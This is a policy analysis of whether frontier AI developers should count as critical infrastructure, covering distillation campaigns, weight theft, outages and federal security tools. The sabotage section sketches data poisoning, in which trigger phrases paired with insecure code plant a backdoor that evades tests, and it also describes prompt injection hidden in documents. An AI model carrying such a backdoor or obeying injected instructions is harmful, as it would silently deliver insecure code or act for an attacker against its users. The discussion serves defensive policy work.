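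In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with its model Claude (Defense One, 2026). The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to distinguish from ordinary use. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models.

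The White House responded on 23 April with NSTM-4, a memorandum to the heads of federal departments and agencies. In it, the White House accused foreign entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation using proxy accounts and jailbreaking (phrasing requests so that a model ignores its restrictions), according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reported.

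According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), NSTM-4 commits the government to share information about foreign campaigns with American AI companies, help the companies coordinate with one another, develop best practices with them and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. The memorandum imposes no penalties, but a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the day before would require a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them.

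The first three commitments resemble the information sharing and voluntary cooperation of the critical infrastructure system, although they concern copying. A practical obstacle is that AI companies are competitors. In April they were still sharing little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed, according to a Bloomberg report that Just Security cites.

In September, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that the advisory lists which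 models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests.

It is harder to establish how much the Chinese companies' progress depends on distillation. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Just Security had argued in the spring that the scale of the campaigns showed distillation was valuable, but that the public record did not show how central it was to any particular company. Readers without access to the underlying intelligence can only partly check the advisory's claim.

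### Known thefts and leaks

The Ding case is the best-documented theft from a frontier AI developer, and it involved no model weights. Ding copied confidential files about the chips Google uses for AI and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, and a later indictment alleged more than 1,000. While still at Google, Ding became involved with one Chinese technology company and, in 2023, founded another that proposed to train large models.

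In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The trade secret convictions stood, and in September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Prosecution can punish a thief and perhaps deter others, but it cannot take back what a competitor has already learned from the stolen files.

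Outsiders have got into developers' systems too, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions two incidents. In 2023, a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. Using a model without permission is much less serious than holding its weights, because the developer can close the account.

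However, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in January 2024. Both developers had already given copies to outsiders, so neither leak required a break-in at the developer. The leaks show that weights can spread too widely to be recalled, but they are weak evidence of how well a company can guard a model it keeps to itself.

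There is still no confirmed public case of someone breaking into a frontier developer and stealing a leading model's weights. The accusations in NSTM-4 and the September advisory are about distillation. Some officials are preparing for theft anyway. GovExec (2026) reported that the president, in a June memorandum, told the defence secretary and the director of the National Security Agency to work with companies on protocols against the theft, copying or compromise of advanced models.

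The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. However, Chinese companies ran thousands of fraudulent accounts, which they would have had less reason to do if they had the weights. This suggests the companies did not have them, although an intelligence service could hold a copy without sharing it with industry.

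### How long stolen weights keep their value

The most common reason for doubting the danger of weight theft is that models age quickly. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek estimated in the technical report on its V4 model that it was about three to six months behind the frontier. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* cited earlier estimates of seven to ten months for Chinese AI in general. If these figures are about right, a Chinese company that stole a newly released model would gain a real but temporary advantage, because China's own industry could probably build a comparable model within a year.

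As a model ages, it loses competitive value faster than it loses its capacity for harm. A model that can help someone find flaws in a water company's software can still do so after better models exist, unless the company has used those better models to fix the flaws. An intruder who stays inside a developer's network can also keep up by stealing each new model as it appears. The Cipher Brief article argues that the greatest risk is the theft of unreleased models. A thief who took one would have its abilities before most defenders did.

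A thief without enough computing power would also struggle to offer a stolen model to millions of customers. Chinese companies cannot produce as many AI chips as Nvidia, and Huawei's are less powerful than Nvidia's best, according to Lawfare. A Chinese technology blogger said a shortage of computing power was part of the reason DeepSeek V4 was limited to text.

Serving a small number of users takes far fewer chips. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Newer models that work for hours on a single task use many more tokens, so the total cost can still be high, but an intelligence service could reserve its chips for a few valuable operations. The chip shortage therefore limits commercial use of stolen weights more than espionage or sabotage.

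If anyone can download an open-weight model that is only a few months behind the frontier, a thief gains only the difference between that model and the stolen one. For many criminals, that difference would hardly justify the effort of breaking into a frontier developer. It could still matter a great deal where a modest improvement lets a model do something for the first time, such as carry out a complex cyberattack without help.

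The narrow gap may be partly a result of copying. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, said in a comment quoted in Just Security that distillation of American models was part of the reason for China's rapid progress. If better defences against distillation slowed the open-weight developers, the gap would widen and the weights of the newest American models would become more valuable to steal.

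## Which AI systems must keep running and which must stay secret

According to Premise 2 of the mismatch argument, the main danger at frontier AI developers is the copying of model weights. One objection is that an AI service that hospitals, banks and armies rely on has become a kind of utility, so the country must also worry about outages. If so, a definition of critical infrastructure based on loss of function suits at least part of the AI industry.

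### The case for treating AI as infrastructure

In its August 2026 report, Americans for Responsible Innovation defines the AI sector as everything whose primary purpose is "the development, training, deployment, and operation of AI systems". The group divides the sector into brains (the models, including their weights and evaluation software), brawn (data centres), building blocks (chip design and manufacture) and benefit delivery (the platforms that serve models to customers). Power lines and fibre cables built specifically for AI computing also count. Under this definition, an organisation can belong to the sector even if nobody yet depends on its models.

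Most of the group's evidence of dependence on AI shows only that people use it. AI-related federal contracts grew by almost 150 percent, to $675 million, in the year to August 2023. In a 2024 survey, 64 percent of federal employees and 51 percent of state and local employees used AI applications at least several times a week. About half of professional programmers use AI tools every day. The Pentagon has made Palantir's Maven system an established programme so that it can eventually spread throughout military command.

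But people can use a tool every day and still manage without it for an afternoon. Americans for Responsible Innovation also cites, in a footnote, a 2025 study in which only 5 percent of the surveyed organisations had put an enterprise-grade generative AI tool into production. Some of the uses the group lists are older than chatbots. Banks have relied on AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, and the energy industry has long used machine learning to analyse data from grid sensors. Such systems don't have to run on a frontier developer's servers, so they might well keep working if ChatGPT or Claude failed.

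Pendleton and colleagues look further ahead in their December paper for the Carnegie Endowment, describing AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. AI also needs power, water and telecommunications, so a failure in either AI or infrastructure could spread to the other. They also expect AI gradually to replace workers, which would make these services dependent on it because fewer people could step in when it goes wrong.

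They compare the situation with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. An AI failure at a bank might produce an unnecessary fraud alert, they write, but a failed control system at a utility could cut off electricity or water. They want resilience measures now, before it becomes too expensive to reverse course. This is a good argument for caution when utilities adopt AI, but a weaker one for designating AI developers as critical infrastructure, because utilities already belong to a critical infrastructure sector and officials can help them prepare for AI failures.

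Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to go further and use a national security memorandum to make AI a critical infrastructure sector. A lead agency would develop security and resilience standards with industry and other agencies, and identify "systemically important entities" to prioritise. It could also coordinate the use of powers such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct some private production. Intelligence agencies would assess risks to the sector and share what they legally can with companies. The group asks Congress to set up a CISA task force that would audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centres and work with companies on enforceable standards. It also wants Congress to fund security research through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

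Jessica Maksimov, a co-author of the proposal, told CyberScoop that CISA should lead the sector because it already coordinates across government and because AI will spread through many industries. Matt Hayden, the former homeland security official, predicted a turf war over the role.

Americans for Responsible Innovation devotes most of its threat analysis to disruption. One paragraph covers weight theft and distillation, and another covers side-channel attacks, in which a spy infers secrets such as encryption keys from a data centre's sounds or power use. Energy and communications take up most of three pages. The group warns that an attack on a specialised substation could put a data centre out of action for months, and that most AI data centres have only short-term backup power. Even a centre with power can't serve anyone if an attacker has cut its fibre links. Losing 0.1 percent of data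 packets can also stall a training run, according to the group, but that interrupts no public service.

Weight theft was one of the group's reasons for wanting a new sector, but none of the recommendations mentions model weights. The audits and the research money could still help against theft, especially if auditors examined which employees could access the weights.

### The Iranian strikes on Amazon data centres

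On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reported that the strikes knocked out two of the three "availability zones" in Amazon's Emirati region. Amazon keeps these zones physically separate so that a single accident won't disable them all. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider.

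Amazon said the strikes had caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply (Fortune, 2026), and warned that recovery would be "prolonged" (Nation Thailand). The outages affected banking and payments (Kahn, 2026) and also disrupted ride sharing, food delivery and business software.

The known damage from the attack was to ordinary cloud computing, although Americans for Responsible Innovation presents it as a case of an adversary targeting AI infrastructure. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the US military runs the unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, but the military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. The attack is therefore strong evidence that a state will bomb data centres in wartime and weaker evidence that anyone depends on AI models. Frontier models run in similar buildings, which a drone could also take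 offline, and the encryption and strict login controls that protect secrets would not prevent that.

### What happened when AI services failed

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed within about two hours of each other. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Claude began producing errors at about 13:23 UTC, Grok failed at 13:30, and ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex followed shortly before 15:00. Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" without naming an outside supplier. The three companies identified no common cause, and the status pages of Microsoft's, Amazon's and Cloudflare's cloud services showed no major failure at the time. Some users also had trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google did not confirm a fault.

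*Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) counted more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States. The complaints show that people noticed the outage, but little about how much it harmed them. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) pointed out that AI outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to go down together.

The overlap matters because an account with a second provider, the simplest precaution against an outage, is useless if both providers fail at once. Switching providers can also cause problems. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in systems that use several AI providers, documents "retry storms", in which badly designed software keeps resending failed requests and spreads the overload.

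Researchers have measured the effects of earlier outages most closely in the stock market, which keeps detailed records of every trade. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) studies 21 full outages of ChatGPT during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024, comparing each five-minute interval with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. During the outages, small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6 percent and their number of trades by 6.3 percent. Prices were about 9 percent less volatile, and trading was slightly cheaper. The proposed explanation is that ChatGPT gives many investors similar advice, which leads them to overreact together, and that an outage interrupts this.

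Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, also found that trading fell during ChatGPT outages, but they attribute the smaller price movements to a loss of informed trading. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* similarly reports that prices took longer to absorb new information. On either interpretation, the market changed a little but kept working. These results may understate dependence on AI as a whole, because some investors could have switched to another model.

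A longer interruption came in 2023, when Italy banned ChatGPT. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) studied how the ban affected the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a website for sharing code. According to the summary in *Beyond Code* (2025), neither the quantity nor the quality of their work changed significantly overall. Less experienced programmers did better at first, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code or distracting them. But the ban was short and easy to get around, and the models of 2023 could do far less of a programmer's work than today's.

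There is less evidence about workplaces that have since reorganised around AI. Most studies observe people while the models are available, as *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) points out. That study instead followed knowledge workers through four days without language models and then interviewed them. Such a study can show how far the tools have become part of someone's working day, but a hospital or a power company would need its own test.

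None of the measured effects comes close to "debilitating", the statutory standard. For now, the reply to premise 2 depends more on how quickly organisations are adopting AI than on the damage outages have done. That adoption is still a reason to prepare, because the September outage affected coding tools and the interfaces that connect other companies' software to the models, as well as chatbots.

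### Sabotage and poisoning

If someone alters a model, it can do harm even while it stays online and its weights stay secret. Premise 2 compares copying with interruption but omits alteration.

One method is data poisoning. An attacker might publish web pages that pair an unusual phrase with insecure computer code, hoping a developer will collect them as training data. The model could then learn to write insecure code whenever the phrase appears. The developer's tests would probably not include the phrase, so the model would pass them. Americans for Responsible Innovation also describes prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a finished model malicious instructions, for example by hiding them in a document it reads.

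Such tampering can spread widely because many products rely on the same few models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls this an "algorithmic monoculture" and warns that it can make many systems fail in the same way. The tampered version of Amazon's coding assistant came from Amazon itself, so users had little reason to suspect it. People are also poor at catching a machine's mistakes. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a review of 74 studies from health care, aviation and the military, which found that human oversight weakens once an automated system offers an answer.

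Corruption can also happen by accident. *FailureAtlas* concludes that the most dangerous faults in systems built on several AI providers are mostly silent. The server returns a success code, but the content of the answer is wrong. A monitoring tool that counts failed requests would not detect these faults. A utility prepared only for outages could therefore miss a failure that was already affecting its decisions.

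Sabotage, like an outage, is sometimes reversible. A developer can restore the model from a clean copy of the weights if it discovers the tampering and knows when it began. If the training data was poisoned, the developer may have to retrain the model. Outputs that customers have already used, such as insecure code, would also need checking.

Strict limits on who can reach the weights help prevent both sabotage and theft, but the protections against each overlap only partly. To sabotage the stored weights, an attacker must be able to change the file, not just read it as a thief would. A saboteur who poisons public web pages may not need to enter the developer's systems.

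Sabotage of a model, like election tampering, is easier than theft to describe as a loss of function, because a model that gives corrupted answers no longer does its job properly. The case for designating AI as critical infrastructure is therefore stronger if sabotage is a serious part of the danger, even if premise 2 is right about copying and outages.

### Four cases

One company may run a popular service, keep an unreleased model and sell a specialised tool to a few customers. These systems need different protection, so this section covers them separately.

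| System | Must it keep running? | Must its weights stay secret? | Does it pass the loss-of-function test? | Would designation help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used closed model | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, and more likely as dependence grows | Yes, more with outages than with theft |
| Unreleased internal model | Not for the public | Yes | Not on its own | Mainly through warnings about spies |
| Host of open-weight models | Yes | No | If enough essential services depend on it | Yes |
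| Little-used model with dangerous abilities | No | Yes | No | Little, unless officials rank models by danger |

Supporters of designation are mostly thinking of widely used closed models, whose developers sell access but keep the weights. Americans for Responsible Innovation would designate both the models and the platforms that serve them. Whether a model meets the statutory test depends on who uses it and for what. A two-hour outage would be a nuisance for people who use the model to write emails, but it could cause serious trouble at a hospital that relies on the model for part of its emergency work.

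The federal services that come with designation would mainly help the developer of such a model deal with outages. The developer would receive threat intelligence but would otherwise have to protect the weights largely by itself. A government partner that judged the company by its service's reliability might pay little attention to weight security.

An unreleased internal model does not meet the statutory test on its own, because nobody outside the company depends on it yet. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a broader definition, which includes training and weights and does not require a model to be on sale. In practice, the model would probably be covered along with its owner, because designation applies to industries and not to individual models.

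Oddly, this means that if two developers held equally capable unreleased models, the one that also sold a popular service would have the stronger claim to government help. The most useful help for the unreleased model would be a warning that a particular group was trying to break in. Plans for restoring service to the public would be irrelevant. But sabotage would matter if the developer used the model to help build its successor, because the successor could inherit a hidden flaw.

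The main duty of a company that hosts open-weight models is to keep the service running. Anyone can download the weights, so there is no point in stealing them, although the host must still protect its customers' data and any private versions they have made. Integrity matters too, because a customer who sees only the answers can't easily tell whether the host has altered the model.

A failure at one company hosting an open-weight model is less serious than it would be with a closed model, because another company can run the same weights. But customers can move only if the other host has enough spare chips, and running the model themselves is hard. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) analysed 705 failures reported by users of open-source models and traced the main problems to configuration and deployment rather than flaws in the models. Designation as critical infrastructure suits a large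 host, because the system was built to deal with failures at major providers. A separate AI sector might add little if officials already treat the host as part of the information technology sector.

The last case is a model with dangerous abilities and few users, such as a specialised tool for finding flaws in software or designing toxins. A month offline would set back a few research teams, but theft of the model could do very large damage. Anthropic's Mythos Preview illustrates the abilities involved. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the company reported that the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. A much smaller developer might build a narrower tool with comparable skill at one task and have far less money for security.

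The statutory test would exclude this model, but its developer could still enter the system as part of an AI sector. The developer would then probably rank low, because President Biden's 2024 memorandum bases the choice of systemically important entities on whether their disruption or malfunction could cause nationally significant harm, and few people would notice if this model stopped working.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology classify AI systems partly by their potential impact on health, safety and security. If officials counted what a thief could do with a model, this one would move close to the top of the ranking, even with only a few dozen users.

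## What each critical infrastructure tool does against theft

To copy a frontier model's weights without the developer noticing, a foreign intelligence service needs a way into the network, access to the weights, and a connection that can send out terabytes of data without attracting attention. A government tool is useful if it blocks one of these steps or alerts the developer before the copying is finished. According to the mismatch argument, the tools that come with critical infrastructure status help keep services running (premise 3) but do little against copying (the first half of premise 4).

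The table rates each tool as federal agencies usually provide it. "Helps" means the tool makes secret copying noticeably harder or more likely to be discovered. "Neutral" means it might help in some circumstances but wouldn't make much difference by itself. "Little use" means it deals with a different problem. Nobody seems to have published a trial of these tools against weight theft, so the ratings are judgements based on how each tool works.

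| Tool | What it was made for | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity planning and restoration priority | Keeping or regaining service in an emergency | Little use | The service never stopped, and restoring it doesn't recover a secret |
| Incident response | Removing attackers and restoring systems | Neutral | It can cut a theft short, but only if someone notices |
| Vulnerability scanning | Finding known flaws before attackers use them | Neutral | It closes the easy routes, and a state has others |
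| Network monitoring | Detecting intruders | Helps | It can reveal a theft in progress |
| Threat intelligence and information-sharing centres | Warning companies about attackers | Helps | Spy agencies may know of plans that a developer can't see |
| Site security assessments | Protecting buildings from attack and disaster | Neutral | Guards and locks stop a burglar but not a remote hacker |
| Exercises | Rehearsing response and recovery | Little use | The usual scenario begins with an incident that everyone knows about |
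| Incident reporting | Showing the government which attacks are happening | Neutral | A report could warn other developers, but an unnoticed theft produces none |

Premise 3 is right about continuity planning and exercises, and mostly right about incident response. It is wrong about monitoring and threat intelligence, which work against spies as well as saboteurs. The first half of premise 4 fits most of the list, but a developer worried about theft would probably value these two exceptions most.

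### Continuity planning and exercises

Until 2025, companies and officials held their confidential talks under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). CISA's *CIPAC Charter* (2022) lists planning, incident response, recovery and reconstitution among the council's activities, which is largely what one would expect from premise 3.

A company that plans for continuity works out which functions are essential, how long each could be down and what would replace it. The government can also give the company priority for repairs. Under the federal Telecommunications Service Priority scheme, for example, telecoms companies restore enrolled organisations' lines before other customers' lines.

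An AI developer's plan might include backup power, spare servers and a second data centre. None of these makes the weights harder to copy, and storing extra copies may make theft easier. The plan could still help in a small way by keeping door locks, cameras and access records running during a power cut, which would stop a thief from using the confusion as cover.

Exercises also emphasize incident response. In a tabletop exercise, managers and officials talk through an invented emergency. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its forum for working with companies on cyber threats, has already held tabletop exercises with the AI industry, which Mitch and colleagues describe as focused on incident response. In November 2026 a trade group for infrastructure operators likewise urged chief executives to test their response and recovery, as Geller reported in *Infrastructure security alliance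 tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery* (2026).

The organiser of such an exercise normally begins by telling the players that something has gone wrong, but when a theft is secret, discovering it is the hardest part. A developer would learn more from an exercise in which testers try to break in and remove the weights. RAND's framework for protecting weights includes such tests, but Mitch and colleagues found no detailed standard for them in the official and industry guidance they examined.

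### Incident response

After a cyberattack, government specialists can help a company find out how the intruder got in, shut them out and rebuild its systems. This help could be very valuable if a developer's staff noticed strange traffic a week into a three-month theft, because the thief would have only part of the file, and a model with large gaps in its weights won't work properly.

After a thief has taken the whole weights file, responders can still find the route the thief used, which helps protect the next model, and work out what else the thief took. They need records of who connected to which machine and how much data left the network. A developer that rushed to wipe its machines and start again, as a company recovering from ransomware might, could destroy this evidence.

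For an AI developer, then, federal responders would be useful mainly as investigators, since there would usually be no outage to repair.

### Scanning, monitoring and site assessments

CISA scans the systems that a company exposes to the internet and tells the company about known flaws. It also publishes a catalogue of flaws that attackers are already exploiting, which anyone can read, with or without critical infrastructure status. Fixing these flaws would make even a state's hackers work harder, but they could switch to a flaw that nobody has published, or bribe an employee. A large developer presumably scans its own systems already, so the scans would be most useful to a small company with a dangerous model and few security staff.

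Monitoring is more promising because it can catch an intruder who has already got in. CyberScoop lists Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation among the federal systems an industry gains access to when it is designated critical infrastructure. The programme gives federal agencies tools that show which devices and users are on their networks. A developer with such tools might spot an unfamiliar laptop, or an account that has suddenly gained access to the weights.

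State hackers try to look like ordinary staff. The Volt Typhoon group, for example, used administrative tools already on its victims' networks, a technique called living off the land. Against such an intruder, a developer needs to monitor the weights themselves. The developer could record every program that reads the weight file and limit how much data can leave the machines that hold it. Mitch and colleagues recommend such limits, first in software and at higher security levels in hardware, to slow a theft and give staff time to react.

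General-purpose security standards don't yet cover the theft of model weights well. Mitch and colleagues took the 126 measures that RAND recommends for security levels SL2 to SL4 and looked for them in five sets of guidance, including CISA's voluntary performance goals for all critical infrastructure. They found no detailed standard for monitoring interactions with weights, for repeatedly checking every device that has access to them, or for having four independent layers of security. A developer could meet all of CISA's goals and still lack the protections that matter most for its weights.

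These gaps support the first half of premise 4, but not for the reason in premise 3. Mitch and colleagues attribute many of the gaps to AI security being a new field. A focus on outages can't be the whole explanation, because one of the standards they examined is for payment cards and exists largely to keep card numbers secret. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could fill the gaps with new standards whether or not the president designates AI.

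Like scanning, site security assessments protect only some of the routes to the weights. An assessor who visits a data centre typically looks at fences, doors, cameras and backup power. These checks are worthwhile because someone who gets into the building may be able to carry out several terabytes on a pocket-sized drive, but they don't stop a remote hacker. Assessors could add more relevant checks, such as whether a technician can plug a drive into a server that holds weights, but they would need to know what to look for.

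### Threat intelligence and information-sharing centres

The government might help most by telling a developer that a particular group is trying to break in. Infrastructure agencies already follow some of the likely thieves. US officials have warned that Chinese intrusions into infrastructure serve espionage as well as preparation for disruption, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank. Analysts who track a group because it threatens the power grid may learn about methods it would also use against an AI company.

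Mitch and colleagues sketch how sharing could work. In their example, intelligence agencies discover a phishing campaign, in which messages trick a developer's employees into giving up their passwords. The agencies write a "tearline", a version of the warning that leaves out their secret sources, and a lead agency passes it to the developers' security teams. The teams look for signs of the campaign and report back even if they find nothing. The lead agency combines the answers, removes the companies' names and returns the results to the intelligence agencies. Any developer that found something then receives more details.

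None of this requires AI to be a critical infrastructure sector. The September joint advisory on distillation named six Chinese companies and described their methods even though AI was not a designated sector. Designation would give the government a stronger reason to keep sending such warnings and a regular channel for them.

Companies can also warn each other through information sharing and analysis centres, which industries run themselves. In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed a centre for frontier developers, but none existed when Mitch and colleagues wrote later that year. They suggested that developers might instead form a special interest group within the existing centre for information technology companies. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, had already agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats.

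The record of sharing schemes in other industries is mixed. Mitch and colleagues point to federal platforms that companies hardly used or that did not improve the quality of threat information. They also cite a 2019 survey of IT staff at organisations that used threat intelligence, in which only 17 percent named sharing centres as their primary source. A security team can also receive more warnings than it has time to read and miss an important one. The benefits are therefore likely to be modest, but even one specific and timely warning could prevent the theft of a developer's weights.

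### Whether a silent theft would trigger a report

The 2022 incident reporting law, known as CIRCIA, would make some companies tell CISA about serious cyberattacks. CIRCIA is harder to fit into premise 3 than the other tools because it explicitly covers secrecy. It defines a "covered cyber incident" as a substantial cyber incident that meets CISA's criteria, which must include at least one of several effects. One is a "substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of an information system or network. The others include serious harm to the safety of operations, disruption of business, and unauthorised access through a compromised cloud provider or other supplier.

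Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) lists four criteria in CISA's proposed rule, any one of which is enough for an incident to count. The first is the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a confirmed theft of frontier weights would almost certainly qualify, even if the developer's service was never interrupted.

Espionage was also part of the reason for the law. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to concerns that followed the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks. In the SolarWinds attack, Russian hackers hid malicious code in routine software updates and used it to spy on government agencies and companies for months. Colonial Pipeline was a ransomware attack that interrupted fuel supplies.

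The rule is not yet in force. Congress gave CISA 18 months from the April 2024 proposal to finish it, so it was due in October 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure*. CISA missed the deadline and held online meetings in the spring of 2026 to hear more from industry. It sent a final version to the White House on 1 October, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026), and the rule was still awaiting review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Meanwhile, CISA has expanded its existing incident reporting form to collect more detail about attackers' techniques.

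The rule may cover AI developers even if no new sector is created for them. The proposal would cover most large organisations in the existing 16 sectors, and Fisher Phillips' *New Federal Cybersecurity Reporting Rules are on Their Way* warns that this will include many businesses that have never thought of themselves as critical infrastructure. A frontier developer that counts as part of the information technology sector would probably be covered because of its size alone. But Covington reports that many companies at the meetings asked CISA to drop the size test. If CISA did so, coverage of AI developers would depend on narrower criteria, and designation would matter more.

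A company would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred, as JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* explains. A developer that never notices the theft of its weights would therefore never have to report it. Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* notes that CISA could subpoena a company that it suspects of failing to report, but the company can't provide information it doesn't have.

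It is less clear whether a developer must report an intrusion when it finds an intruder on a server that holds weights but can't tell whether any data left. The developer could conclude in good faith that it has no evidence of a "substantial" loss of confidentiality, and its lawyers might encourage that conclusion. If the intruder came in through a cloud provider, the unauthorised access would be reportable under the proposal even without such a loss. A developer that rents its computers might therefore have to report an intrusion that a developer with its own data centre could leave unreported.

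Some losses would fall outside the rule even if the company knew about them. For example, a researcher who describes a secret training method to a rival over dinner has not caused a cyber incident. Distillation is also hard to fit under the rule, because it doesn't require a break-in.

An outsider might discover the theft first. If the FBI found a developer's weights on a foreign server and told the company, the company would then have reason to believe an incident had occurred, and the 72-hour reporting period would begin. Whether companies report thefts they didn't notice may depend on how well government intelligence detects them.

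A late report still has some value, because CISA could use it to warn other developers that the same group may be inside their networks. But companies that fear lawsuits have a reason to say as little as possible. The White House's AI task force met on 12 November and discussed how to encourage infrastructure companies to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

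### What developers and experts wanted from government

For their 2025 study, Mitch and colleagues interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Their chapter on voluntary cooperation covers three kinds of help that a private security company would struggle to provide: classified information about threats, test attacks by government hackers, and background checks on staff. Critical infrastructure status would provide much more of some of these than of others.

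Developers ask most clearly for classified information. Anthropic had asked the government for "systematic collaboration between frontier AI companies and intelligence community agencies" and for faster security clearances. According to the interviews, what the government already shares is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and the number of agencies contacting companies confuses them. One industry expert complained that officials send too much technical data that companies can get themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend on security. The study cites an industry interview from the same day for both sets of complaints, so they may largely reflect one person's experience.

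Designation as critical infrastructure would give developers a lead agency and a regular place to receive briefings. The Department of Homeland Security has also sponsored security clearances for people at critical infrastructure companies in the past. But cleared employees can't share classified information with uncleared colleagues, and they need a specially protected room to read it in. Google and some other large companies already work with classified material, while newer developers may lack such rooms.

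Designation also wouldn't make spy agencies look harder for threats to AI developers. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving the subject a higher priority in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which guides what American agencies collect. The administration can do that without creating a sector. The National Security Agency (NSA) has an AI Security Center that shares intelligence and tests defences, but it mainly serves defence contractors, so a developer gets access through a contract with the military.

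Designation comes closer to supplying staged attacks than any other kind of help. In adversary emulation, also called red teaming, friendly hackers copy the methods of a real opponent and try to break in. Several AI developers already hire or employ such teams, but government teams can add methods known only from classified intelligence, and they can take longer. Mitch and colleagues found that commercial tests typically last two or three months, while CISA spent eight months on one federal agency, imitating a foreign state that wanted to remain inside the network. The CISA test is much closer than an ordinary security audit to how a spy would try to steal weights.

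CISA offers these tests free of charge to critical infrastructure companies, and Mitch and colleagues propose extending them to frontier developers. Red teaming therefore comes with critical infrastructure status and would help against theft, which counts against the first half of premise 4. However, the company has to agree to a test, and it may worry that officials will see its secrets or use the results to justify regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a "purple team", in which the attackers work openly alongside the company's defenders. This would build trust but would be a weaker test of whether the defenders can detect a hidden attacker.

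Background checks mostly need legal authority beyond the critical infrastructure tools. Only American citizens can get security clearances through the normal process, but AI companies employ many researchers from abroad. A tailored check for links to foreign intelligence services could include them, but the agency that handles clearances would need new powers and procedures to run it. The agency also had a large backlog in 2025.

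The government has vetted workers in some infrastructure industries, but under rules specific to those industries. Chemical plants, for instance, once had to screen staff against a terrorism watchlist, and the screening identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Such a list would rarely include a spy. Mitch and colleagues also warn that checks aimed at terrorism and espionage may miss an employee who is careless or short of money.

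Federal contracts can also impose security duties. Rules that were close to completion in October would require contractors that handle sensitive government information to follow NIST security standards and report breaches within 72 hours, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026). The rules would apply to an AI developer because of what it sells to the government. But they protect the government's information, which would not automatically include the developer's own weights.

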